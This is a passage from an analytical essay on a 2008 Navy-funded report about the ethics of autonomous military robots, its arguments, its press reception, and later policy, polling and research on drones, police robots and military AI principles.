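If this is right, robots shift some of the harm of war from soldiers to civilians at home, and a leader who counts only military casualties will underestimate it. The report doesn't make this connection, and it discusses counter-tactics more than 30 pages after its main reply to Asaro. Critics could use the point to argue that leaders will start wars without realising how much harm will follow, while defenders could reply that leaders who do realise it will remain cautious.

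There is little evidence for desperate retaliation. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, named American drone strikes among his reasons. But al-Qaeda was killing American civilians before the United States had armed drones, so his statement can't show that drones increased the danger. The prediction of quick victories has even less support. The United States used armed drones in Afghanistan for almost 20 years, and in 2021 the Taliban took the country back, mostly by outlasting the Americans.

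The report also doesn't consider that the weaker side might use robots itself. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at bombers parked on distant air bases. Lin and colleagues expected an outmatched opponent to use unconventional methods like this, but Ukraine attacked military targets and used the technology they thought would favour the stronger side.

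### Law and policy on the threshold for war

The main international rule on starting a war is in the UN Charter, which forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The rule applies whatever the weapon, and the report says in its first reply that the requirements of a just war do too.

International texts on autonomous weapons say little about whether these weapons make war easier to start. The CCW's 2019 guiding principles ask states that develop them to consider the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorists, but don't mention the risk of more wars. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution expresses concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation to non-state groups, but a preamble creates no obligations. The 2008 report also raised the first two concerns, though there is no sign that the resolution's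 drafters took them from it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers the weapons but not the decision to go to war. President Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes outside war zones came closer to addressing that decision. It set a preference for capturing suspects over killing them, and it allowed a lethal strike only against a continuing, imminent threat and with near certainty that no civilians would die. It bound only the executive branch, and the next administration replaced it with looser rules in 2017. The War Powers Resolution is harder to replace because Congress would have to amend it. But as the Obama and Trump administrations interpreted it, a president has the least need to consult Congress about attacks that put no Americans in danger.

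## Effects on soldiers, occupied populations and society at home

Robots may keep some soldiers out of danger, but other soldiers have to serve beside the machines and civilians have to live among them. Besides proliferation and enemy counter-tactics, the concerns Lin and colleagues discuss near the end of their report include trust within a squad, a robot's self-defence, the reaction of occupied populations, "comfort" robots as sexual partners for troops, dependence on technology, and police use. They also list a space race, the use of ethicists to justify military robotics, robot rights, and calls for a precautionary halt to research.

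The argument for comfort robots is weak. Lin and colleagues point to the women whom the Japanese army forced into sexual slavery in the Second World War, and suggest that robots could serve the same purpose without exploiting anyone. That would be an improvement only in an army that would otherwise exploit women, and Lin and colleagues concede that most armies do without military prostitutes.

Later evidence bears mainly on squads, occupied populations and the police.

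### A squad with a witness

Soldiers' loyalty to one another sometimes leads them to hide a crime. In their introduction, Lin and colleagues present a robot's cameras as a remedy, because soldiers who know that a robot will report them should behave better. Later they warn that, while a robot is watching, a soldier who doesn't know why a comrade is doing something, or on whose orders, might withhold justified help.

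Both effects could occur together. No published experiment appears to have tested either with a military robot, but trials of police body cameras give some idea of the first. In a trial that began in Rialto, California, in 2012, officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. A much larger trial, with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints, so cameras don't reliably improve conduct.

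A recording also has no effect until someone acts on it. In 2012 an Australian soldier's helmet camera filmed a comrade shooting an Afghan man who was lying in a field. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation first showed the footage to the public in 2020, and police charged a former soldier with murder in 2023. A robot could send its recordings straight to headquarters, but that would help only if the officers there wanted to know what had happened.

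In *Teaming with a Robot*, Ortiz, Fiorella and colleagues (2010) tested the more general worry that a team works less well when a machine takes a member's place. They had 144 American soldiers fight simulated battles in 36 teams of three riflemen and a gunner. The gunner first fired a machine gun beside the others, then operated one from another room through a camera. The soldiers rated their teamwork slightly higher with the remote gun, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But every team used the remote gun second, so practice may explain the gain. The gun also had a human operator and didn't report anyone.

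*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* deals more directly with misconduct. Each team had two people and a supposed AI, played by a confederate of the researchers. Unethical acts by the AI had a significant effect on nearly all measures of trust. The report considers the reverse case, in which the people misbehave and the machine informs on them.

A robot might also change what soldiers think is right. In *Robots in the Moral Loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen, Momen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with an adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. The cadets then faced a written dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. About half moved towards the utilitarian option when their adviser recommended it, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. Most of these cadets shifted again when advised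 to put civilians first instead. People may change an answer simply because they are asked again, and no lives depended on these answers. The result is still a little surprising given what soldiers say they would do. At a workshop for *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), military participants wanted robots to stay in an auxiliary role and people to remain responsible. They said soldiers would rely on a robot's advice only if they deeply trusted its technology.

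### Soldiers who name their robots

Lin and colleagues mention in passing that some soldiers felt attached to robots that had saved their lives. They include this under dependence on technology, which they don't think is a strong concern. They argue that people have become worse at calculating since the calculator was invented, but nobody wants to give up calculators.

Carpenter's *The Quiet Professional* (2013) looked at attachment more closely, through interviews with 23 American bomb-disposal personnel who drove their robots by remote control. According to ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016), she was by then a research fellow in Lin's group at Cal Poly, which links her work to the report through its authors, though newspapers had also covered her topic.

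Her interviewees insisted that a robot was a tool, but many talked about it as if it were more. One team slept in its truck for days at a time with its robot in the aisle, and the youngest member named it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle. When a bomb destroyed another man's robot, his colleagues put up a sign that read, "Why did you kill me?" A technician described a sense of loss, though nothing close to losing a friend.

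Soldiers' attachment to robots matters because an army sends a robot to a bomb to avoid risking a soldier, and soldiers who hesitate to lose the robot may put themselves in danger. Carpenter's interviewees reported that a threat to the robot did not affect their decisions, though one sergeant preferred to keep a robot he knew, mostly because he would have to learn the quirks of a new one. PBS NewsHour's 2013 headline, *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, was a stronger claim than her interviews supported.

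However, people are not always good judges of their own motives. In a simulation described by the University of South Australia (2019), participants working with a robot that had been given human traits took on more work and personal risk to avoid endangering it. It is unclear from the university's announcement whether the participants had military training, and bomb technicians who have seen what a bomb does to a person might choose differently. Carpenter also warns that her small sample can't represent the whole profession. The two findings suggest that armies should observe what soldiers do with their robots, since interviews could miss a moment's hesitation.

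Dependence on robots also looks more serious in her interviews than in the comparison with calculators. When the robots lost radio contact, ran out of battery or spun in circles for no apparent reason, someone had to put on a bomb suit and go on foot instead. Some participants worried that people who relied too much on robots would get less practice at the alternatives.

### Life under armed drones

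Soldiers can learn a robot's habits by working with it every day, and Lin and colleagues expected people under occupation to get used to robots through experience too. They noted that the insurgency in Iraq had caused far more casualties than the war against its government, and suggested that robots could keep the peace after a war without risking soldiers' lives or abusing anyone. Critics objected that machines in the streets would not win hearts and minds. Lin and colleagues replied that people's worries would "soon ease" once they saw robots behave at least as well as human peacekeepers. They added that robots would not rape, loot or taunt, and that designers could make them look friendly.

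Later, the report says more cautiously that winning people over probably takes diplomacy and human relationships that machines could not yet provide.

No army is known to have policed an occupied town with autonomous robots. The nearest evidence comes from people who lived under armed drones, which human pilots controlled remotely. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, draws on more than 130 interviews about American strikes in north-western Pakistan, including some with survivors and witnesses. Residents described drones overhead day and night. Some avoided funerals and meetings, or kept their children home from school. The strikes had gone on for eight years by then, long enough for familiarity alone to have eased people's fear if it was going to.

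The researchers couldn't visit the area, and a Pakistani organisation that represented victims helped to arrange interviews, so they may have heard from the people the drones had hurt most. By contrast, the political scientist Aqil Shah reported in the *Washington Post* in 2016 that 79% of the 147 people he interviewed from North Waziristan endorsed the strikes. Many hated the militants. Neither group was a random sample, but both accounts could be true, since someone can want a drone to kill the local Taliban commander and still be afraid of it.

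In fairness to Lin and colleagues, they had predicted trust only in robots that behaved well, and these drones had killed civilians. Russian pilots did much worse in Kherson, in southern Ukraine. A UN commission reported in May 2025 that they had used small drones to hunt civilians and had killed almost 150.

Even a well-behaved robot builds trust only if people can see its good conduct. A drone that has correctly held fire a thousand times looks the same from the ground as one that is about to fire. A soldier at a checkpoint can lower his rifle or explain himself through an interpreter. A ground robot could perhaps learn to do some of this, so the hope of building trust expressed in the report is more plausible for a robot at a checkpoint than for a drone at 10,000 feet.

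### Robots in the police

Lin and colleagues expected military robots to move into civilian life, where they might guard buildings, control crowds and chase criminals. They thought that a robot killing a child at home would have greater repercussions than one doing so in a distant war. They also asked what kind of consent the public should give before robots are used this way.

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. The police put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to him by remote control and killed him. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. A grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

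The Dallas case raises the question of whether police still need to kill when a robot keeps them out of danger, though it doesn't test autonomy because the robot made no decisions. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), American police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if he poses a serious danger to officers or other people. An officer who sends in a robot can't easily claim self-defence, but the suspect may still endanger others, and the Dallas gunman said he had planted bombs.

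Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot should be able to defend itself against an American civilian who threatens to destroy it, given what taxpayers paid for it. It could move away or call for help, but it probably shouldn't use lethal force, since police generally can't kill someone just to save property. In March 2024, a man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a state police robot dog, Roscoe, three times. Roscoe was unarmed, but police still arrested the man.

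California has dealt with consent by requiring a vote. Under a 2021 state law, a local elected body must approve the police's policy for military equipment, including remotely operated vehicles, at a public meeting. San Francisco's police submitted such a policy, and on 29 November 2022 the city's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would do. The police said they might attach explosives to the robots but did not plan to attach guns. After protests, the supervisors reversed themselves a week later, banned police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee. They do not appear to have lifted the ban since. The required vote is a workable answer to the question Lin and colleagues asked, though nothing suggests that California's legislators got the idea from the report.

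Other rules cover only some armed robots. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, but its law doesn't prohibit weapons such as tear gas. Federal law prohibits flying an armed drone without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. Neither law covers ground robots. In October 2022, six manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, but this doesn't prevent a police department from attaching explosives to a robot it already owns.

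Privacy law is also unsettled. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to look into a man's greenhouse from a helicopter. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's programme of filming most of the city from the air, because it could track people's movements for weeks. A drone that answers one emergency call is closer to the helicopter case, but a fleet that saves all its video may resemble Baltimore's programme more.

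### What people thought of lethal robots

For *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin surveyed people online about armed robots. The survey closed in October 2007, a year before Lin and colleagues finished their report. The table shows the share of respondents who accepted an autonomous robot on average across six roles, in two of those roles individually, and in situations where it might kill someone.

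| Group | Respondents | All roles | Reconnaissance | Crowd control | Taking life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers | 234 | 53% | 88% | 31% | 31% |
| Military experience | 127 | 55% | 85% | 32% | 44% |
| Policymaking experience | 69 | 62% | 90% | 43% | 45% |
| General public | 116 | 43% | 77% | 21% | 25% |

Crowd control was the least popular role. Of all respondents, 78% accepted human soldiers doing it, but only 30% accepted autonomous robots. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people object to robots in roles where they expect force against non-combatants. If so, the public was most doubtful about the kind of work robots would do in an occupied town or at a protest.

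The respondents also disagreed with the report about how well robots should behave. A robot would pass one of the report's tests if it made no more mistakes than a typical soldier, but two thirds of the respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Only 32% wanted the same standards.

The respondents to Moshkina and Arkin's survey were not a representative sample. Of the 430 people who gave usable answers, over half had worked in robotics research, some belonged to more than one of the groups surveyed, and most had volunteered after seeing an announcement or a press article. Moshkina and Arkin emailed 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied. Of the 87 people who didn't finish, 43% stopped when the questions turned to the use of soldiers and lethal robots, so the survey may overstate acceptance.

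A later Ipsos poll, conducted in 28 countries around the end of 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, found more opposition. In that poll, 62% of adults opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. Because the polls used different questions and samples, it is impossible to tell whether opinion had hardened. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more favourable to such weapons when they read that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. A single poll result is therefore a poor guide to how the public would react in a real war.

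### Rights and blame

Lin and colleagues write that, for now, robots are morally no different from a hammer or a rifle. A robot might matter for its own sake if it could set its own goals, or perhaps only if it also had consciousness and emotions. They cite the technologist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that robots will demand legal equality by 2029 and receive it. They think the only sure way to avoid this is never to build a robot that can choose its own goals, though a ban on such robots would be hard to enforce.

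People already blame machines that are not persons. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which 40 students played a scavenger hunt with Robovie, a humanlike robot controlled by a hidden researcher. All of them found the seven objects needed to win $20, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Most argued with it, and about two thirds held it at least partly accountable. In the survey by Moshkina and Arkin, 41% thought an autonomous robot would bear significant responsibility for a lethal error. These results show how people treat robots, but they are not evidence that robots have interests that can be harmed, which a claim to robot rights would require.

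Lawmakers have mostly moved away from the idea of legal personhood for robots. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence.

### Where weapons policy stops

Directive 3000.09 and the CCW texts deal with how weapons select and attack targets. Neither covers the police, because the directive binds only the Defense Department and the CCW applies to armed conflict. In the United States, the Constitution limits police searches and use of force, and human rights law protects the right to life more widely.

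The law of occupation covers part of the concern about hearts and minds. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in occupied territory from threats of violence and bans measures of intimidation. An army that made its patrol robots frightening to intimidate a town could break these rules, but it probably would not break them just because people were uneasy around a robot that behaved properly.

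American military personnel already have to report suspected war crimes, so a soldier who sees one in a robot's video must report it. The CCW draft calls for traceable weapons but has no rule on who must watch a robot's footage of nearby soldiers or how long an army must keep that footage.

No treaty or directive deals with a soldier's affection for a machine. Armies can handle this attachment through training and design, for example by having soldiers practise losing a robot and by keeping spares that work the same way. They could also make bomb-disposal robots look less like animals or people, though the report recommended the opposite for robots that patrol a town.

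## The research agenda and who acted on it

Lin and colleagues expected new problems to appear as robots developed, and the last pages of *Autonomous Military Robotics* set out work for others, starting with civilian robots. Military inventions often reach civilians, so Lin and colleagues think that people who study military robots may also have a duty to look ahead to civilian ones. They ask whether the robots already helping to care for the elderly in 2008 let families pass their obligations to machines that couldn't supply the emotional side of care. They also ask about robots as teachers, domestic help and explorers, and whether robotic planes, trains and cars raise special problems.

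Eight conclusions follow. Lin and colleagues rarely say who should act on them, but the subject usually makes it clear:

1. Engineers should aim for robots that act at least as ethically as soldiers. It is too early to demand perfect ethics, and even the lower standard is difficult because a robot must reliably tell fighters from civilians.
2. The military should not rush. Robots may save soldiers' lives and reduce war crimes, but a bug in a weapon can kill. Engineers must therefore test rigorously, and policymakers should study related rules, such as how the Federal Aviation Administration handles unmanned aircraft in domestic airspace.
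3. The military should balance secrecy with public disclosure, so that people can anticipate risks. The example is space, where robots could be very valuable to the armed forces but the public knew little about American plans.
4. Engineers should consider combining programmed rules with learning, since each has serious problems alone. If they build the robot around virtues, someone must first work out what a "warrior code of ethics" contains.
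5. Until that is possible, engineers may program robots to follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement instead. The robot would still have to identify its targets correctly.
6. Lawyers should clarify who is responsible for accidents, in military and civilian life, because accidents will continue. Product liability law offers some guidance, but courts had not tested it on robots with much autonomy.
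7. Ethicists and others should discuss the whole range of issues more fully, since nobody can assess a risk without first identifying it. The issues run from whether anyone may deploy autonomous robots at all to whether robots should have rights.
8. Engineers should treat discrimination among targets as one of the most urgent problems. In the meantime, the military could confine lethal robots to "kill boxes", let them attack only machines or weapons, leave out any self-defence, or give them non-lethal weapons until they prove reliable.

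The report's most practical advice is to limit lethal robots temporarily, because an army could do this without waiting for better software. Most of the other recommendations are for more research, with no office, budget or deadline specified. Lin and colleagues want engineers, ethicists, psychologists, policymakers and others to work together across borders, and think the field could become as broad as bioethics. They call the general public a "key stakeholder" but give it no specific role.

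### "We are going to need a warrior code"

The public first heard about the report mainly through headlines. According to Cal Poly's list of the coverage, Wired's Danger Room blog ran an item titled *What's Next? Robot Rights for Battlefield 'Bots?* on the day the university released the report. Lin and colleagues had said they did not want to dwell on robot rights.

The most influential article, *Military's killer robots must learn warrior code*, appeared in The Times of London two weeks later. It opened with a warning of "untold atrocities" at the robots' "steely hands" and called the report the first serious work of its kind. Much of the article was accurate. It explained why no one can fully predict how a program with millions of lines of code will behave, described the proposal to mix rules with learning, and quoted the warning about a rush to market. It also quoted Lin as saying that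 military robots "can't be pacifists" and would need a warrior code.

The Times left out the main argument for building the robots, that they might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. It also simplified the question of blame. Lin and colleagues had listed seven candidates for responsibility, from the designers to the robot itself, and mainly held the commander responsible. The Times left out the commander and named only the robot, its programmer and the American president.

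Other outlets took their stories from The Times and added mistakes. io9's *Robots Must Study To Be Warriors, Claim US Navy* said the Navy had written the report, mainly to keep robots from rising up against people. Newser's *Killer Robots Pose Danger to Humans* (2009) also called it a Navy report. Gizmodo's *Navy Says Combat Robots Multiplying Fast, Need "Battlefield Ethics" Pronto* called it the military's first step in investigating a warrior code. Engadget warned that what people don't understand "can eventually hunt us down and kill us". It also reported as fact that a software fault had made American robots aim at friendly soldiers, although Lin and colleagues had written that later accounts denied this.

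Cal Poly's own repository names the Office of Naval Research as publisher, which makes some of the confusion about authorship understandable. In an interview with Mustang News, the Cal Poly student paper, Lin was quoted as saying, incorrectly, that all ground vehicles had to be unmanned by 2015. The figure in the report is one third. At the time of the interview, the authors were working on a second edition and waiting for feedback from the Navy. No second edition appears on Cal Poly's list of the group's reports.

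Lin and colleagues hoped to address the risks before "speculation, incomplete information, and hype" filled the gap in public discussion. The coverage suggests that a careful report was not enough to prevent this, especially when its most quotable idea was a code to control killer robots.

The writer Nicholas Carr read the report more closely in a post on his blog Rough Type, *The artificial morality of the robot warrior*, which quotes long passages on programming and asks whether ethics can be separated from emotion. Carr wrote that the authors didn't address this. They had noticed the question, but left open whether a virtuous robot would need emotions. The question matters because their case for robots counts the absence of anger as an advantage, and a robot without anger would presumably have no compassion either.

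In a comment on Carr's post, a reader named David Evans described a February 2008 meeting where British ethicists, military lawyers, engineers and procurement staff discussed the same subject. He recalled them concluding that deploying such a weapon might itself be a war crime unless someone could program the rules of engagement into it or guarantee that everyone in range was a combatant. He said the procurement staff were shocked to realise that they might be buying weapons they could not legally use. This is one man's recollection, and the conclusion is probably too strong, since the law does not require everyone near a target to be a combatant. But his account suggests that procurement staff, whom the eight conclusions barely mention, needed legal advice as much as engineers did.

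Lin presented the findings to other ethicists in Cincinnati on 7 March 2009, as the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group had announced in *Cal Poly Researcher to Speak on War-Robots Panel at APPE 2009* (2009). A robotics conference in Japan had invited the group for May. Sharkey still doubted that the armed forces understood the technology, and in August he told Times Higher Education that the military had "a strange view of AI based on science fiction" (*Danger, danger*, 2009).

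### From war robots to robot cooks

Lin and colleagues' next publication on the subject was *Robots in War*, a shorter version of the report, which appeared in a collection in 2009. It discusses military robots in any country, while the report had mostly discussed American ones. Otherwise it repeats much of the report almost word for word, including the mistake about congressional mandates. The paper brought the findings to academic readers but contained little of the research that the report had called for.

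*International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 law review article by Lin, Gary Marchant, Arkin, Lucas and others, compares binding treaties with looser arrangements, such as codes of conduct and regular talks between governments. The 2008 report's eight conclusions did not cover how states might agree on limits, although Lin and colleagues had suggested earlier in the report that stopping the spread of robots would probably take new treaties.

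Lin, Abney and Bekey then edited *Robot Ethics* (2012), which Cal Poly describes as the first volume of its kind. In one of its military chapters, Sharkey, a leading critic, makes his own case. The successor was *Robot Ethics 2.0: From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and by then Lin was writing mostly about cars. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, later funded his group to study predictive policing and then kitchens run by AI and robot cooks.

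The authors pursued the questions on the report's page about civilian robots, including those about cars and domestic help. Lin also kept working on military ethics. According to CNAS, his other funded reports cover soldier enhancement and "hacking back" against cyberattacks.

### Lin's testimony on human dignity

In April 2015 Lin spoke to the CCW experts in Geneva as a member of an advisory group at the UN's disarmament research institute. The 2008 report had called discrimination among targets one of the most urgent problems. In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) set aside such technical limits as "possibly solvable over time" and focused on human dignity, which the report had barely discussed. He thought the dignity objection would last longer because better engineering could not remove it.

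Critics argued that respecting dignity requires accountability, a remedy for victims, and respect for the person killed. Lin suggested that states might solve the accountability problem by simply making someone responsible, which would also give victims someone to claim compensation from. He admitted that this might be unfair to the person chosen. In 2008 he and his co-authors had written that the commander was "rightly to blame", so he had become more cautious about this part of the argument.

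Respect was a harder problem, because a computer can't understand what it means to kill someone. But Lin doubted that war demands such understanding. He argued that soldiers don't consider the gravity of each shot, and some kill out of hatred. Nobody expects respect from a bullet or a dog, even though a dog thinks much more like a human than a machine does. If moral reflection is necessary, he said, perhaps the people who design and deploy the weapon could do it.

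Lin then used two German court decisions to show that dignity can reasonably outweigh security. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because it treated the passengers as objects, or as numbers to weigh against a larger number. In 2004 the court had rejected broad powers to eavesdrop on suspects at home, also partly because of dignity. Lin suggested that a similar complaint might apply to autonomous weapons, because a computer represents people only as numbers.

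The comparison with the airliner is incomplete, as Lin partly acknowledged. The passengers were innocent, but the law allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters. The objection that a computer represents its target as numbers would also apply to a guided missile. To distinguish the missile from an autonomous weapon, a critic would have to explain why it matters that the autonomous weapon's computer also chooses the target.

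Lin also raised the less familiar objection that robots might aim too well. If nearly every shot were fatal, deaths among those shot could exceed what humanitarian guidelines accept. This seems to be a problem with where the robot aims, because a weapon accurate enough to kill every time could probably be programmed to wound. Lin also asked whether a robot needs to be lethal at all, since a soldier may shoot to kill to save his own life, but a robot has no life to protect. This is a better reason for non-lethal robots than the one in the report, which recommended them mainly as a precaution until the technology proved reliable.

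Lin ended without supporting or opposing a ban. He said the concepts of dignity and human control needed to be clearer first, since otherwise the case against the weapons came down to a "yuck" factor, which had also led people to oppose blood transfusions. Stanford Law School's summary of his testimony was firmer, stating that killing by machines violates a right to dignity. Lin again called for clearer concepts before anyone could judge a ban in *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), a Defense One essay he adapted from his speech.

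Lin had also become less sure that full autonomy would arrive. The 2008 report described it as close but not yet achieved. According to Stanford CIS's *Military Robots*, he later said that many people were "rightly skeptical" that AI would ever reach anything called full autonomy. After seven years, he took the moral objection to the machines more seriously, but he still did not think that critics had made the case for a ban.

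### Who cites the report

Vincent Müller's 2020 entry on the ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard academic reference, names the main arguments against autonomous weapons and then refers readers to pages 73–86 of the report for a detailed list of issues. Those pages contain the six groups of challenges. The list is probably the most useful part of the report, and it has held up better than the claim to have solved the problem of responsibility.

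The report's influence on later policy documents is harder to trace. *Losing Humanity* and Heyns's 2013 report to the UN raise several of the same concerns, but their writers could have taken these directly from earlier work. Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro had published many of the objections before December 2008, and Lin and colleagues cite them.

By March 2026, Cal Poly's repository had recorded 24,336 downloads of the report by Lin and colleagues, but only 247 views of the page that describes it. Most readers must have gone directly to the file, perhaps from a search engine, and automated programs may account for some of the downloads. The repository does not record citations by other authors, and it counts only two mentions in the news, while Cal Poly lists more than a dozen press items from 2009 alone. The downloads show that the report remained easy to find and attracted interest for years,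 but not that it changed anyone's policy.

### Ethics in the Pentagon's plans

Lin and colleagues complain that the Pentagon's roadmap for 2007–2032 never used the word "ethics" and barely mentioned risk. The complaint is partly unfair, because their next paragraph quotes the roadmap's call for a patient "crawl-walk-run" approach to armed robots while engineers prove each one's reliability. They also adopt the phrase for their own advice on testing.

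Later plans dealt with the subject more openly. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, published a few months after the report, said that leaders would have to resolve "legal and ethical questions", including responsibility for mistakes, before authorising a machine to make lethal decisions. It called for discussion early enough to guide development. The Defense Department's own roadmap for 2011–2036 said that people would keep control over choosing targets for the foreseeable future. Lin and colleagues had called for a similar early discussion, but the timing alone doesn't show that Air Force planners had read their report.

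The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, went much further into how an agency should handle ethics. DARPA had asked it to study new technologies with military uses, and it published *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* in 2014. The council recommended that senior leaders take a continuing part in ethical questions and that each agency set up five procedures:

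- screen proposed research for ethical, legal and social problems;
- review in more depth the proposals that raise concerns;
- monitor projects for new problems and correct them midway;
- engage with the public where necessary;
- check periodically whether the procedures themselves work.

It also recommended that agencies train their programme managers and find outside experts, and that research institutions help their scientists with such questions. Unlike the 2008 conclusions, it identifies people inside an agency who must act at a particular stage. A programme manager screening a proposal for a sentry robot could ask, before anyone built the robot, how it would respond to surrendering soldiers. But the five procedures don't specify which answers would stop a project, so an agency could follow them all and still approve everything.

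Lin may have had some contact with the council's work. New Times' *SPEAKING HYPOTHETICALLY* reported that he had taken part in a briefing hosted by DARPA and the National Academies, which included the council. This would be a personal connection at most. Herbert Lin, one of the study's editors, is a different person.

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five ethical principles for artificial intelligence that DARPA later used as the starting point for its ASIMOV programme. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed them after about 15 months of consultation. The principle of responsibility requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the system. The "governable" principle requires that they be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like many texts on autonomous weapons,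 the principles make people responsible but do not specify who is accountable for a wrongful attack.

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was the first office to put the principles into practice. In 2022 the department merged it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and in 2025 it placed that office under its head of research and engineering. In his January 2026 strategy for AI, Defense Secretary Hegseth promised "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI in place of "utopian idealism".

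The principles still had some legal force within the department then, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons that use AI to comply with them. The update the president ordered in June could change that. That summer, The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reported that the department was still rewriting its policies. If the new directive dropped its reference to the principles, they could still exist without binding the people who approve weapons.

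Some work on ethics continued at lower levels. The Department of the Air Force had created the post of Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer. According to Prosthetic Gods' *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons*, its first holder was Joseph Chapa, a philosopher and former Predator drone pilot who has since retired from the Air Force.

*Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (DVIDS, 2026) describes a training program that West Point cadets and a software company developed for officers who will command autonomous weapons. The user plays through a tactical scenario, assigns tasks to the weapons or to human teams, and receives an ethical score. The exercises are meant to build four abilities, which the cadets call understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. For example, an officer has to learn what the weapon can and can't do before deciding where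 to send it.

Lin and colleagues wanted a warrior code for the robot, while the cadets are trying to teach the person who uses it. The cadets' approach fits the report's view that the commander is responsible, and it doesn't require solving the problem of machine morality. But it depends on the scenarios and the scoring, because an officer could learn to score well on the cases the designers thought of and still make a bad decision in one they missed, such as sending a robot to a road at dusk.

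### Paying ethicists to study weapons

Sharkey's warning that armies might use ethicists as cover applies to the report, since the Navy paid for it. Lin and colleagues answered that anyone could tell whether a military was sincere by how much it spent on ethics and whether it ignored the advice.

Spending is a poor test of whether a military is sincere about ethics, because one that used ethicists as cover would also spend money on ethics. The $7.5 million that the Navy committed to moral robots in 2014 is therefore consistent with either motive. It would be more informative to know whether the money ever paid for research that led to a weapon being delayed or cancelled.

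A better test is whether the military follows the advice, but outsiders can apply it only if they know what the military decided and why. Lin and colleagues wrote that much of the work on military robots was probably secret. Their reply to Sharkey therefore depends on the greater disclosure they request, although they don't connect the two. The Navy does not appear to have published a response to the report, so it is hard to say whether it rejected the recommendations, adopted some or took no action.

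Some evidence suggests that the Navy did not dictate the conclusions. According to Mustang News, the Cal Poly researchers had proposed the study themselves. Lin also reached a similar position on a ban in 2015, when he was advising a UN institute. But the Navy could still have influenced the conclusions by choosing whom to fund. It would have had less reason to support a proposal that began from Sparrow's view that such weapons are unethical, and the researchers who accept military money are probably not representative of ethicists in general.

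A military can also use an argument long after its grant for the research ends. In 2026 an American official at the UN talks argued that human judgment in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant", and warned against an international standard that would stigmatise innovation, The Spokesman-Review reported. Lin and colleagues had also compared robots with fallible soldiers, but to argue for building robots carefully, and nothing suggests that the official was quoting them.
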